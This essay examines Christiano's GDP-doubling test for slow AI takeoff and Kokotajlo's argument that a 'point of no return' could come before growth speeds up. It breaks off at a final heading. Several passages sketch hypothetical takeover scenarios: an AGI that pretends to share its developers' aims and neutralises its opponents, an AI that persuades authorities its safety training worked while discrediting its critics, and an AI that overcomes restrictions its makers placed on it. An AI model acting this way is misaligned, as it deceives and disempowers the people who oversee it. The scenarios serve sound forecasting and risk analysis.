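# Christiano's GDP-doubling definition of slow AI takeoff and Kokotajlo's case against GDP metrics

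## What does the four-year-doubling test say, and why did Christiano propose it?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who study the risks from AI have long disagreed about how abrupt it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden one. One difficulty was that "slow" and "fast" had no fixed meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020)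 notes, it is still unclear when a takeoff has begun or ended.

In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano proposed a way around this based on economic growth. Roughly, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) observed that many people had adopted this definition, then argued against it. He worried that the "point of no return", his term for when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come before growth had visibly sped up.

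Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center and a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Before that, according to Patel, he led alignment work at OpenAI, whose board he has recently joined. Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress and was the corresponding author of the AI Impacts page that checks Christiano's definition against economic history.

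### Output and doubling times

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is GDP for the whole world, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates that GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years.

Any steady growth rate can be converted to a doubling time and back. If output doubles in *n* years, it grows each year by a factor of the *n*th root of two.

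| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A four-year doubling therefore means that the world economy grows at about six times its usual pace for four years, which has not happened in living memory.

### The test

Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling, and meant the pattern to continue. In a slow takeoff, annual growth should therefore stay at around 19% for a while before it reaches 100%, and at around 9% for a while before it reaches 41%.

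The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts, which is how Kokotajlo restates the condition. If the two intervals could overlap, every growing economy would pass the test, however sudden the jump. Suppose output doubles during 2040. If the economy was not shrinking beforehand, output also at least doubled from the start of 2037 to the end of 2040, because those four years include 2040.

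Suppose world output grows by 12%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 50% in successive years, and then by 100%. Output more than doubles in the first four years (1.12 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30 ≈ 2.18). Those four years end a full year before the 100% year begins, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

In a second path, output grows by 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% in successive years, and then by 100%. Growth of 10% would already be extraordinary for the world as a whole, and 30% more so, but this build-up is too short for output to double before the final year. The first four years multiply output by only 1.55, so the takeoff is fast. If the four-year period could overlap with the final year, the last four years would multiply output by 3.0 and the takeoff would easily count as slow.

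The factor of four between the two intervals is partly a matter of choice, but it can be compared with the historical record. AI Impacts took estimates of world output going back into prehistory and looked for any doubling in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, and it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Estimates for these periods are sparse, and the second case is less certain. If the estimates are right, a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard would have precedents in prehistory but none since, as the industrial revolution was not abrupt enough to qualify.

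### Why he expected the four-year doubling to come first

Christiano's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. He thinks that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, because slightly worse things are easier to build. He also thinks the slightly worse one would be nearly as useful, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims hold, the lesser system changes the world before the more capable one arrives. An AI too weak to produce 100% annual growth might still produce 50%, and he guessed that these two stages would be years apart.

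The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A cheaper, cruder version of a technology nearly always comes before the good version, but it can be close to worthless. Christiano thought the historical record supported his claim, and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano measured takeoff in output because faster growth is one of the simpler consequences of very powerful AI to state, and he thought it was a good barometer of the others, including large military advantages. He cared less about growth itself than about what the world would be like when AGI arrived. He expected weaker AI to have already caused upheaval by then, and governments, companies and the public to have had some years to react. On the view he was arguing against, the world looks much as it did in 2018 until one project is suddenly about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large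 enough to prevail over everyone else. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%. A safety plan that depends on governments having already noticed AI's effects might work in the first scenario but be useless in the second.

Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. The two species have similar brains, yet humans have gone to the moon and chimpanzees have almost no technology. If a modest change in design produced that difference, the AI just short of AGI might be close to it in design but have negligible economic value. Christiano replied that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. An optimisation process tends to improve smoothly on the measure it is optimising but can jump suddenly on others, and evolution was not optimising for the ability to build a civilisation.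 AI developers will be optimising for usefulness the whole way, so usefulness should climb more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument and criticises how little engagement it had drawn despite its influence.

Showing that evolution was a special case weakens the analogy, but it is less clear that this independently supports steady progress, since it leaves open how AI designs will progress. Yudkowsky raised this objection, among many others, in a running commentary on the essay, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

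Several of Christiano's shorter replies make the same appeal to a cruder AGI. He answered the objection that AGI will improve itself by saying that a cruder AGI would do so too, only more slowly. Others expected AGI to spread through the economy much faster than earlier AI because it would need less human help to put to use. In other words, they expected a shorter deployment lag, the time between a capability first existing and its being used widely enough to have a given effect. Christiano expected there to be a cruder AGI with an intermediate lag.

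### The trouble with "slow"

Growth of 19% a year is slow only compared with 100%. Christiano knew this and wrote in the essay that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". If the most powerful systems arrive on the same date in both scenarios, AI has done more at any point before that date in a slow takeoff, because the years leading up to it are already full of upheaval, while in a fast takeoff little happens until then. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view suggests, and on Bostrom's scale a takeoff lasting a few years would count as moderate.

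Yudkowsky thought the word "sooner" was a cheat. He pointed out in Yudkowsky and Christiano that people who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence. He has a point, since Christiano's phrase holds the date of superintelligence fixed, and the two camps would put that date in different years.

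The LessWrong writer Raemon made a more practical objection in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long thought "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, and expected policymakers to make the same mistake. A gradual takeoff could well finish earlier, because AI would feed back into AI development throughout, not only at the end. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or else "soft" and "hard". Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of takeoff, also considers "slow" a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still fast and terrifying. Davidson forecast that AI would go from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years.

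Christiano's recent statements show that he does not expect a leisurely process. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that automated AI research could very soon bring a very rapid acceleration in capabilities. Two months later, he told Patel there was a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

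Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's shortform*, would drop the vocabulary of takeoff speeds altogether. He thinks the four-year threshold is arbitrary, and that talk of takeoff speed lets people make other assumptions without stating them, such as that alignment is easy in a slow takeoff. He would rather ask how many years separate the automation of coding from the automation of all AI research, or of nearly the whole economy. One reply granted that the names are bad but defended the spectrum from smooth to sharp as one of the main points on which views of AI safety had divided for about ten years. That defence seems right to me for the spectrum but not for the growth test, which measures the spectrum rather indirectly, as some simple arithmetic shows.

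### A model with two kinds of output

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could advance gradually and still barely register in GDP until it was about to become transformative. Something that starts tiny can grow quickly for years before it noticeably changes a total. A reply under the post adds the arithmetic that makes this precise. Its writer is evidently Christiano, since he treats "Takeoff speeds" as his own work.

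Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is just AI output plus human output. Hold human output constant at *H*, and let AI output *A* multiply by *g* every year. Total output doubles over the coming year when *gA* + *H* = 2(*A* + *H*), which gives *A* = *H*/(*g* − 2). If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output. If it grows tenfold each year, the doubling starts much earlier in AI's rise, when AI output is only an eighth of human output. (If it merely doubles each year, the total never quite doubles in one year, because the human part holds it back.)

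| Growth in total output | AI output triples yearly | AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before the doubling | 2% | 0.01% |
| Third year before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Second year before | 20% | 1% |
| Last year before | 50% | 11% |
| The doubling year | 100% | 100% |
| All four years before the doubling | 98% | 12.5% |

If AI output triples each year, the result is almost exactly borderline. AI goes from next to nothing to parity with humans over the four preceding years, which nearly doubles total output, and any ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. With human output growing 3% a year, the total multiplies by 2.19 over the four years and passes the test. Tenfold annual growth in AI output fails by a wide margin, whether or not human output grows. Yet AI output in the right-hand column grows at a constant rate, without any jumps. Technological progress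 can therefore be smooth while the takeoff counts as fast by the four-year-doubling test, if AI output grows quickly enough compared with everything else.

Christiano thought AI output was growing by more than threefold a year when he wrote the reply, which on this model alone would point to a fast takeoff. He expected the actual takeoff to be slower than the model implies. People and AI systems complement each other, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, which raises output earlier. The supply of computers and other capital will also lag behind the supply of AI labour, and investment cannot keep multiplying at its present rate. However, AI systems might work mostly on AI research, a field with few people in it, so progress could speed up once AI matched millions of human workers, long before it matched billions.

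On balance, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from his original 30% to 40–50%. Most of the increase was in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. A commenter in the same thread thought complementarity was too small to matter, but said that changing their mind about this would make them think slow takeoff was likely.

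## Why might the decisive moment come before economic growth accelerates?

Kokotajlo criticised several uses of GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a post of 29 December 2020 that he labelled a strong opinion, lightly held. They included Christiano's test and Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI". Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she described this as the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25, which is about 32% growth a year. She wanted the definition to specify only the size of AI's effects and leave everything else open, including whether one program or many would cause them.

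Kokotajlo also objected to treating normal growth as evidence that powerful AI must be far off. Some people had told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because AI that was about to multiply growth would already be raising it slightly. Others had argued that, because progress is usually continuous, anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 must think 8% world growth by 2025 almost as likely. He was also wary of using long-run growth trends to predict when AI would arrive. The median projection of David Roodman's model of world output reaches infinity in 2047, which Kokotajlo calculated would put transformative AI in 2037. He thought Roodman would probably agree that this was a poor way to forecast AI.

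### The date that matters

Kokotajlo wanted to forecast the point of no return, which he had written about two months earlier in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The idea comes from planning. A research programme that takes ten years to produce results is of little use if nothing anyone does after the fifth year will change the outcome, even if AI takes another decade to gain control.

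In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI exists but its developers still keep it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. In another, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet good at much else. He also imagines narrow AI systems spreading through the economy and making so much money that political opposition to slowing AI down prevents any slowdown. Growth might already be accelerating in that world, so the point of no return may not come before the acceleration in all of his examples.

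The point of no return depends on which group of people is meant and what they can do, so its date is hard to determine. Kokotajlo allows that the group might lose its influence over several years, or might already have begun to lose it.

### Two capabilities, two lags

Kokotajlo thinks faster world growth would be an effect of better AI, since he doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, could cause it within twenty years or so. He compares using growth trends to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. A point of no return brought on by AI would also be an effect of better AI, but it might depend on different capabilities than faster growth does, and the delay between those capabilities and their effect might be longer or shorter.

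Asked in the comments what he meant by growth accelerating, Kokotajlo suggested 9% a year or more, about three times the usual rate. Suppose AI capable of causing that first exists in year *C*₁ and takes *L*₁ years to have its effect, while AI capable of causing a point of no return first exists in year *C*₂ and takes *L*₂ years. Growth accelerates in year *C*₁ + *L*₁, and the point of no return comes in year *C*₂ + *L*₂. The point of no return therefore comes first whenever

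*C*₂ − *C*₁ < *L*₁ − *L*₂.

The decisive AI can arrive after the growth-raising AI and still have its effect first, if its lag between arrival and effect is shorter by more than the time between the two arrivals.

Suppose AI that could raise world growth to 9% exists in 2030, but companies need four years to deploy it widely enough, so growth accelerates in 2034. AI that could bring about the point of no return doesn't exist until 2032, but it takes only one year to do so, in 2033. An economist looking at the growth figures that year would see nothing alarming. If companies needed only two years to deploy the growth-raising AI, growth would accelerate in 2032, a year before the point of no return.

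A four-year lag is a reasonable assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives only a 25% chance that this will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. These are one writer's guesses, and they allow for the possibility that AI becomes so good at managing its own adoption that the gap is very short. This complicates the model slightly, because a decisive AI arriving in 2032 might also speed up adoption of the AI from 2030.

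Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the decisive moment and the acceleration in growth to come close together. They would have to argue that the capabilities behind each are tightly related and that the lags are similar.

This argument applies less to Cotra's definition than to Christiano's test. Her definition dates transformative AI to when the software exists and assumes that people use it wherever it is profitable, so a slow rollout does not delay the date. If the growth-raising AI in the hypothetical case were powerful enough to meet her definition, transformative AI would arrive in 2030, well before the point of no return. The date would come too late to serve as a warning only if the decisive capabilities arrived before software that met her definition. Kokotajlo therefore thought her definition much better than dating AI by the first year in which world output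 doubles.

### How the point of no return could come first

In some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI becomes skilled at politics or war before it can speed up the whole economy. Those skills might turn out to be easier to develop, and AI researchers have often misjudged which skills would be hard. New capabilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating a large share of the world's jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a political faction might need only one brilliant AI adviser. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs a million dollars a day to run. At $365 million a year, it would be too expensive for almost any job, but a government or a large company could afford it.

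Persuasion is a narrower skill that might come early, and if AI persuasion tools badly damaged public reasoning, people could lose the ability to deal with AI risk without any AI seizing power. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably better than expert humans at using text to change people's policy views and charitable donations, unless the researchers artificially constrained the AI. AI has therefore overtaken experts at one politically useful skill while world growth is still far below 9%. However, persuading people in text conversations is still far from destroying a society's ability to reason. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve as well,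 so that public reasoning would deteriorate but not massively.

Causing a catastrophe might also be easier than causing growth. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. An AI might cause one as part of a blackmail attempt, or people might cause one by accident once the tools had spread. Yet if dozens of actors have this capability, they have had it for some time without using it. In the model's terms, *C*₂ can be early and *L*₂ still very long.

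Other scenarios depend mainly on the lags. To speed up the world economy, companies may have to design and test new products and robots, build the factories and chip plants to make them, and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. That could take several years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo admits that wars often last longer, but he suspects that politics can move faster than war. After reading Yudkowsky, he added that regulation could lengthen the growth lag further. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that people can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. On this view, AI stays largely out of GDP until it is powerful enough to get around regulators, and an AI that powerful could get around everyone else too.

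An AI could win without conquering anything if it neutralised the people who might stop it, because it could then take its time. When Kokotajlo was writing, those people were a small group of researchers and bloggers. An AI whose safety training had failed might only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many respected people would be telling them anyway. This could also happen with AI that has no aims of its own, if a company or government that dismissed the risk used its latest systems to win the argument. The scenario is one of his more plausible ones because the AI would have to do so little. But it assumes the AI is dangerous enough that silencing its critics would decide the outcome.

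Growth could also lag because nobody is selling the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research to themselves, so AI that could accelerate growth would exist before growth accelerated.

Finally, AI may progress too fast for the economy to keep up. AI research tools might improve so quickly that researchers build several better generations of AI, at least one of them decisive, before the first products capable of raising growth have done so. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* supports this possibility by predicting that AI will automate AI research before the wider economy. When AI could readily do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be able to do more than 20% of AI research. The extreme version is the classic fast takeoff, in which all the strategically important skills are closely related, so AI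 goes from being unable to do anything important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply.

Kokotajlo uses this last case to sketch an argument with two branches. If the important skills arrive together, a classic fast takeoff is more likely, and growth figures will change too late to be useful. If they arrive at different times, the skills that raise growth could come before or after the decisive ones, so growth is an unreliable guide to when the decisive ones will arrive.

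The second half of the fork argument is sound, but the first half is incomplete, because skills can arrive together and still improve slowly. Christiano's cruder AGI is such a system, and he expects it to change the economy for years before more capable AGI arrives. Much therefore depends on how long AI does everything badly and expensively, and the fork argument doesn't show how long that period will last.

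### From "could" to "probably"

Kokotajlo says his arguments are not conclusive. He thinks the point of no return could also come as growth accelerates, or years afterwards, and he finds the scenarios that Christiano and others describe plausible too. He says this uncertainty proves his point, since it means GDP is "only tenuously and noisily connected" to what matters.

Uncertainty about the capabilities and lags makes growth a poor guide to the point of no return, but it doesn't support the post's separate claim about which comes first. Suppose the gap between the point of no return and the acceleration of growth follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of four years. The chance that they fall within a year of each other is only about 20%, but the chance that the point of no return comes first is still 50%. Raising that chance to about 69% would require moving the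 centre of the curve so that the point of no return comes two years before the acceleration on average. More uncertainty widens the curve without moving its centre, which shifts only if the scenarios are likely.

Kokotajlo argues that having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. How much more likely depends on how independent they are. Seven independent scenarios with a 10% chance each would give a 52% chance that at least one happens. If they all depended on the same thing, such as a long deployment lag, the total might be little more than 10%. There are also many ways for growth to accelerate first, which the post does not try to list.

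The version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website includes the objection that some acceleration should come first because, even if there are several ways to cause a point of no return, there are many more ways to be economically useful. Kokotajlo replies that many small uses are not enough. To accelerate growth, AI has to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and it "doesn't seem crazy" to him that these would include the tasks needed for at least one point of no return. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it absurd that a point of no return could come before growth accelerates, but it gives little reason to think that order probable, particularly since the 30% is only an illustration.

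In his post, Kokotajlo calls it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return will come before economic growth accelerates, and in a later review of the post he says "probably". He cites the European conquest of much of the world before world growth took off as a precedent, but warns against relying on it heavily. When Christiano pressed him, he agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his points still applied.

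### Another definition of slow takeoff

Kokotajlo proposes to measure takeoff by the conditions that would make the risk easier or harder to manage. In his definition, takeoff is slower the more fully the crucial period meets these five:

- Smaller alignment failures give people something to learn from before a catastrophic one (he calls these warning shots).
- The important AI systems are diverse, as opposed to being adapted copies of one model that might all share a flaw.
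- Many more people are very worried about AI risk.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world is in upheaval, with new technologies changing the strategic situation quickly.

The crucial period is the run-up to the first major potential point of no return. A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with a transformative capability at a time when most influential people think this is very unlikely to happen within the year. Kokotajlo liked the suggestion and wondered about a broader measure of how surprised the relevant people are.

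The list is close to what Christiano cared about, since he too wanted to know what the world would be like when AGI arrived. But it lacks the clear yes-or-no result that made his test attractive. The five conditions have no weights or thresholds, so two people could agree on every fact about a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was slow. They would also have to agree on when the crucial period ended. Kokotajlo accepts this imprecision because he thinks the GDP definition, though exact, measures the wrong thing, and he hopes for better proxies. In the website version, he agrees that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output.

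Kokotajlo thinks his five conditions probably correlate with the four-year-doubling test, though not very strongly, and gives two scenarios in which they give different results. In one, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, there have been plenty of warning shots, many different projects are competing, and everyone is alarmed. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' aims. It neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions show up in the growth figures, and soon afterwards AI research accelerates enormously. Growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by the four-year-doubling test.

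In the other scenario, a government joins forces with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs to produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A full-time year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so the AGI cannot replace many workers. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly. The economy responds slowly because the AGI is so expensive, computing power is scarce, and the AGI has to overcome the restrictions its makers placed on it. Output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but people lost their chance to steer the takeoff before those four years began.

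The second scenario is more worrying for anyone relying on the test, because the reassuring result arrives after it is too late to act. Kokotajlo had promised examples that would work even without his claim that the point of no return may come before growth accelerates, but it comes first in both scenarios, so someone who rejects the claim can reject them too. The mismatch in the first scenario doesn't really depend on that claim, though, since *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* reaches a similar mismatch without any point of no return.

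## How have Christiano and others replied?

Christiano made his main reply in conversation, and Kokotajlo reported it in a later review of his own post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano still expected world growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He gave examples of how AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so that companies can deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better AI exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not significantly change his position. The reply is hard to assess because Kokotajlo doesn't include the examples.

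The reply addresses the growth lag. In the earlier hypothetical, growth-raising AI exists in 2030, and decisive AI exists in 2032 and takes a year to have its effect. Growth accelerates first if companies deploy the growth-raising AI in under three years.

However, if AI shortens development cycles, it should shorten them for AI too. If every delay in the example halves, growth accelerates in 2032 and the point of no return comes in mid-2031, so the order stays the same. The reply works only if AI speeds up the spread of products into the wider economy more than it speeds up the development of the next AI system. Christiano expected AI research to accelerate a great deal. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, a discussion from September 2021, he imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. His reply is most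 convincing for the years before that acceleration begins.

Economic history also gives Christiano little support here. A commenter under the post cited a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies like the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer require costly restructuring and may at first reduce output. Christiano claims AI will be different, so these cases don't refute him, but they mean the missing examples matter.

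### Europe before 1700

Kokotajlo's historical precedent, the European conquests, drew a more detailed reply. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. In 1000 or 1500 it was still unclear whose culture and values would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and other peoples could do little about it. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought this implied that the equivalent of the colonial conquests would happen before anyone noticed faster growth.

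Christiano replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that European growth was "already pretty crazy by 1700". He used population figures for Britain and Spain from the Maddison Project, which compiles long-run economic estimates, and less certain figures for the world.

| Annual population growth | UK | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
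| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by the standards of the time. Christiano pointed out that growth at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied the total by about 4,000, whereas the usual rough estimates are closer to 50.

Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, in which growth reached 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. He thought an observer could not have suspected a new and faster kind of growth until 1700, when the point of no return had already passed. He attributed a similar spurt before 1350 to recovery from disasters. Christiano objected that a long enough period, such as 1000 to 1500, includes both the disasters and the recovery. He argued that the disasters should, if anything, have lowered average growth over that period, yet it was still unusually fast.

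Christiano then compressed the timescale to show what Kokotajlo's story would look like today. In this version, US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Kokotajlo's observer only notices a change at the end of the second doubling, although things were getting clearly crazy during it. Christiano didn't show his calculation, but the British figures roughly fit. At the rates in the table, Britain's population took about 520 years to double and then about 175 to double again, and dividing both by 30 gives about 17 years and six years.

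Kokotajlo conceded that his observer now seemed "pretty silly". He also conceded that the industrial revolution was weaker support than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return, but he still thought such a gap was plausible. If a pandemic or an economic crisis had come first, he said, respectable economists might explain away a seven-year doubling as catch-up growth and noise until about its fifth year.

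Christiano made the stronger case in this exchange. A seven-year doubling means growth of about 10% a year, which is above the 9% that Kokotajlo had suggested as the threshold for acceleration. On this reading, growth in the leading economy accelerates while Europe is taking control, so someone watching that economy would have had some warning, and more than someone watching world output.

The evidence is weak on both sides, though. As Kokotajlo noted, population is only a proxy for output. If income per person was rising, output grew faster than population, which would help Christiano's case. But the early estimates of world output seem to be mostly population estimates multiplied by a roughly constant income per person, so they provide little independent evidence. The causes of growth before modern times are also disputed. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that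 the growth model it examines probably overstates the role of innovation. Some of Europe's growth after 1500 may even have resulted from the conquests, in which case it would have been a sign that the takeover was already happening.

### How unusual is a fast takeoff?

In a discussion in late 2021, Christiano also wrote that he had chosen his threshold roughly "to break any plausible quantitative historical precedent". A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents in prehistory. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong and rewrote the comment to say that he had intended the threshold to be faster than any precedent, but that it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers and suspected that future revisions would make those early accelerations look gentler.

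His scepticism is reasonable, particularly about the older case. AI Impacts had very few data points for estimating how long output would have taken to double before 10,000 BC. World output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, so at that rate the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years.

AI Impacts also describes a more recent near miss, in which world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This didn't count as a fast takeoff only because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200. But output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. A slump and rebound can therefore bring an economy close to failing the test without any technological revolution.

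### Growth on trend until the end

Yudkowsky expects no economic warning. In his discussion with Christiano, he said his main expectation was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thinks world GDP tends to return to its trend, but an AI that can build its own advanced technology could leave the trend for good.

He expects regulation to keep weaker AI from raising growth before more powerful AI arrives. If governments cared that much about doubling GDP, he says, they could open their borders and let people build houses. He says they forbid both, and will forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but it would not remove the legal barriers to trade, migration and hiring across borders. A company whose AI was about to end the world might also be able to use it to make a true self-driving car, but regulators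 would have needed a few more years to approve the car.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to look at the rest of the economy, where AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into data centres. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build these things, but Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so regulators everywhere can make the same mistake without coordinating.

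Christiano's argument requires only some places to be permissive, but together they must make up a large share of the world economy. Suppose they make up a quarter of it and the rest keeps growing at 3% a year. The permissive quarter would then have to grow by about 47% a year for world output to double in four years, or by 31% in a single year for world output to grow by 10% that year. Regulation in most countries could therefore prevent a four-year doubling even if AI transformed the others.

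Christiano accepted that barriers could make takeoff abrupt. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. But Yudkowsky's barriers are mostly outside AI companies, which don't need planning permission to use AI in their own research. If rules slow housing and medicine but don't restrict AI research, they lengthen the growth lag without delaying decisive AI, which makes Kokotajlo's order of events more likely.

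*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that if regulation keeps AI out of industries such as housing, people might have very strong AI tools for some time without becoming much richer. Governments would probably still let people use those tools to make AI safer, so people would have one of the main benefits of a gradual takeoff even though GDP growth was not unusual. The post called for a new term for this situation. A reply suggested looking for better metrics and asked which ones would have shown computers replacing typists.

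Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where the decisive AI would come from. Yudkowsky thinks major inventions often come from places where few people are investing, citing the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor. He thinks companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI while the system that ends the world is an odd prototype that attracted little investment. Christiano thinks this is much less likely once the stakes are obvious and huge sums are going into every promising approach. He again argued that years before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, a cruder one would have done it in a month. He guessed that spending on AI research and development was then about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something more like trillions, though he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the increase came in one sudden jump.

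### A bet on 10% growth

Christiano wanted predictions that people could check before it was too late. His clearest offer was to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", meaning before AI kills everyone or does something comparable. He thought this very likely, but Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, unless perhaps someone used AI to fake mass support for building more housing.

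Only Christiano could collect on the bet. He would win as soon as growth reached 10%, but if it never did, Yudkowsky would not win until doom, when nobody would be left to pay him or admit that he had been right. Christiano could pay Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky could repay the money with interest if growth reached 10%. That would solve the financial problem, but Yudkowsky would still not get the credit. Christiano acknowledged that they would need a way to give it to him, and they finished the conversation without agreeing on terms. A later LessWrong commenter, who was open to a two-to-one bet against Christiano's slow takeoff, expected the same problem.

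Christiano and Yudkowsky would also have had to agree on what counted as 10% growth. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound, such as 10% growth after a pandemic year with none. He also said his view did not rule out 10% growth from AI, though such growth would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. Christiano worried that the signal might come too late to be useful.

The bet is closer to Kokotajlo's question than to Christiano's own test. At 10% growth, output doubles in a little over seven years, so a single such year would be far from a four-year doubling. But it would pass Kokotajlo's 9% mark, and it would have to happen while people were still around. The bet would still not settle their disagreement, because people could lose control of AI long before doom, and Christiano could then win after the point of no return.

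### How many things have to happen?

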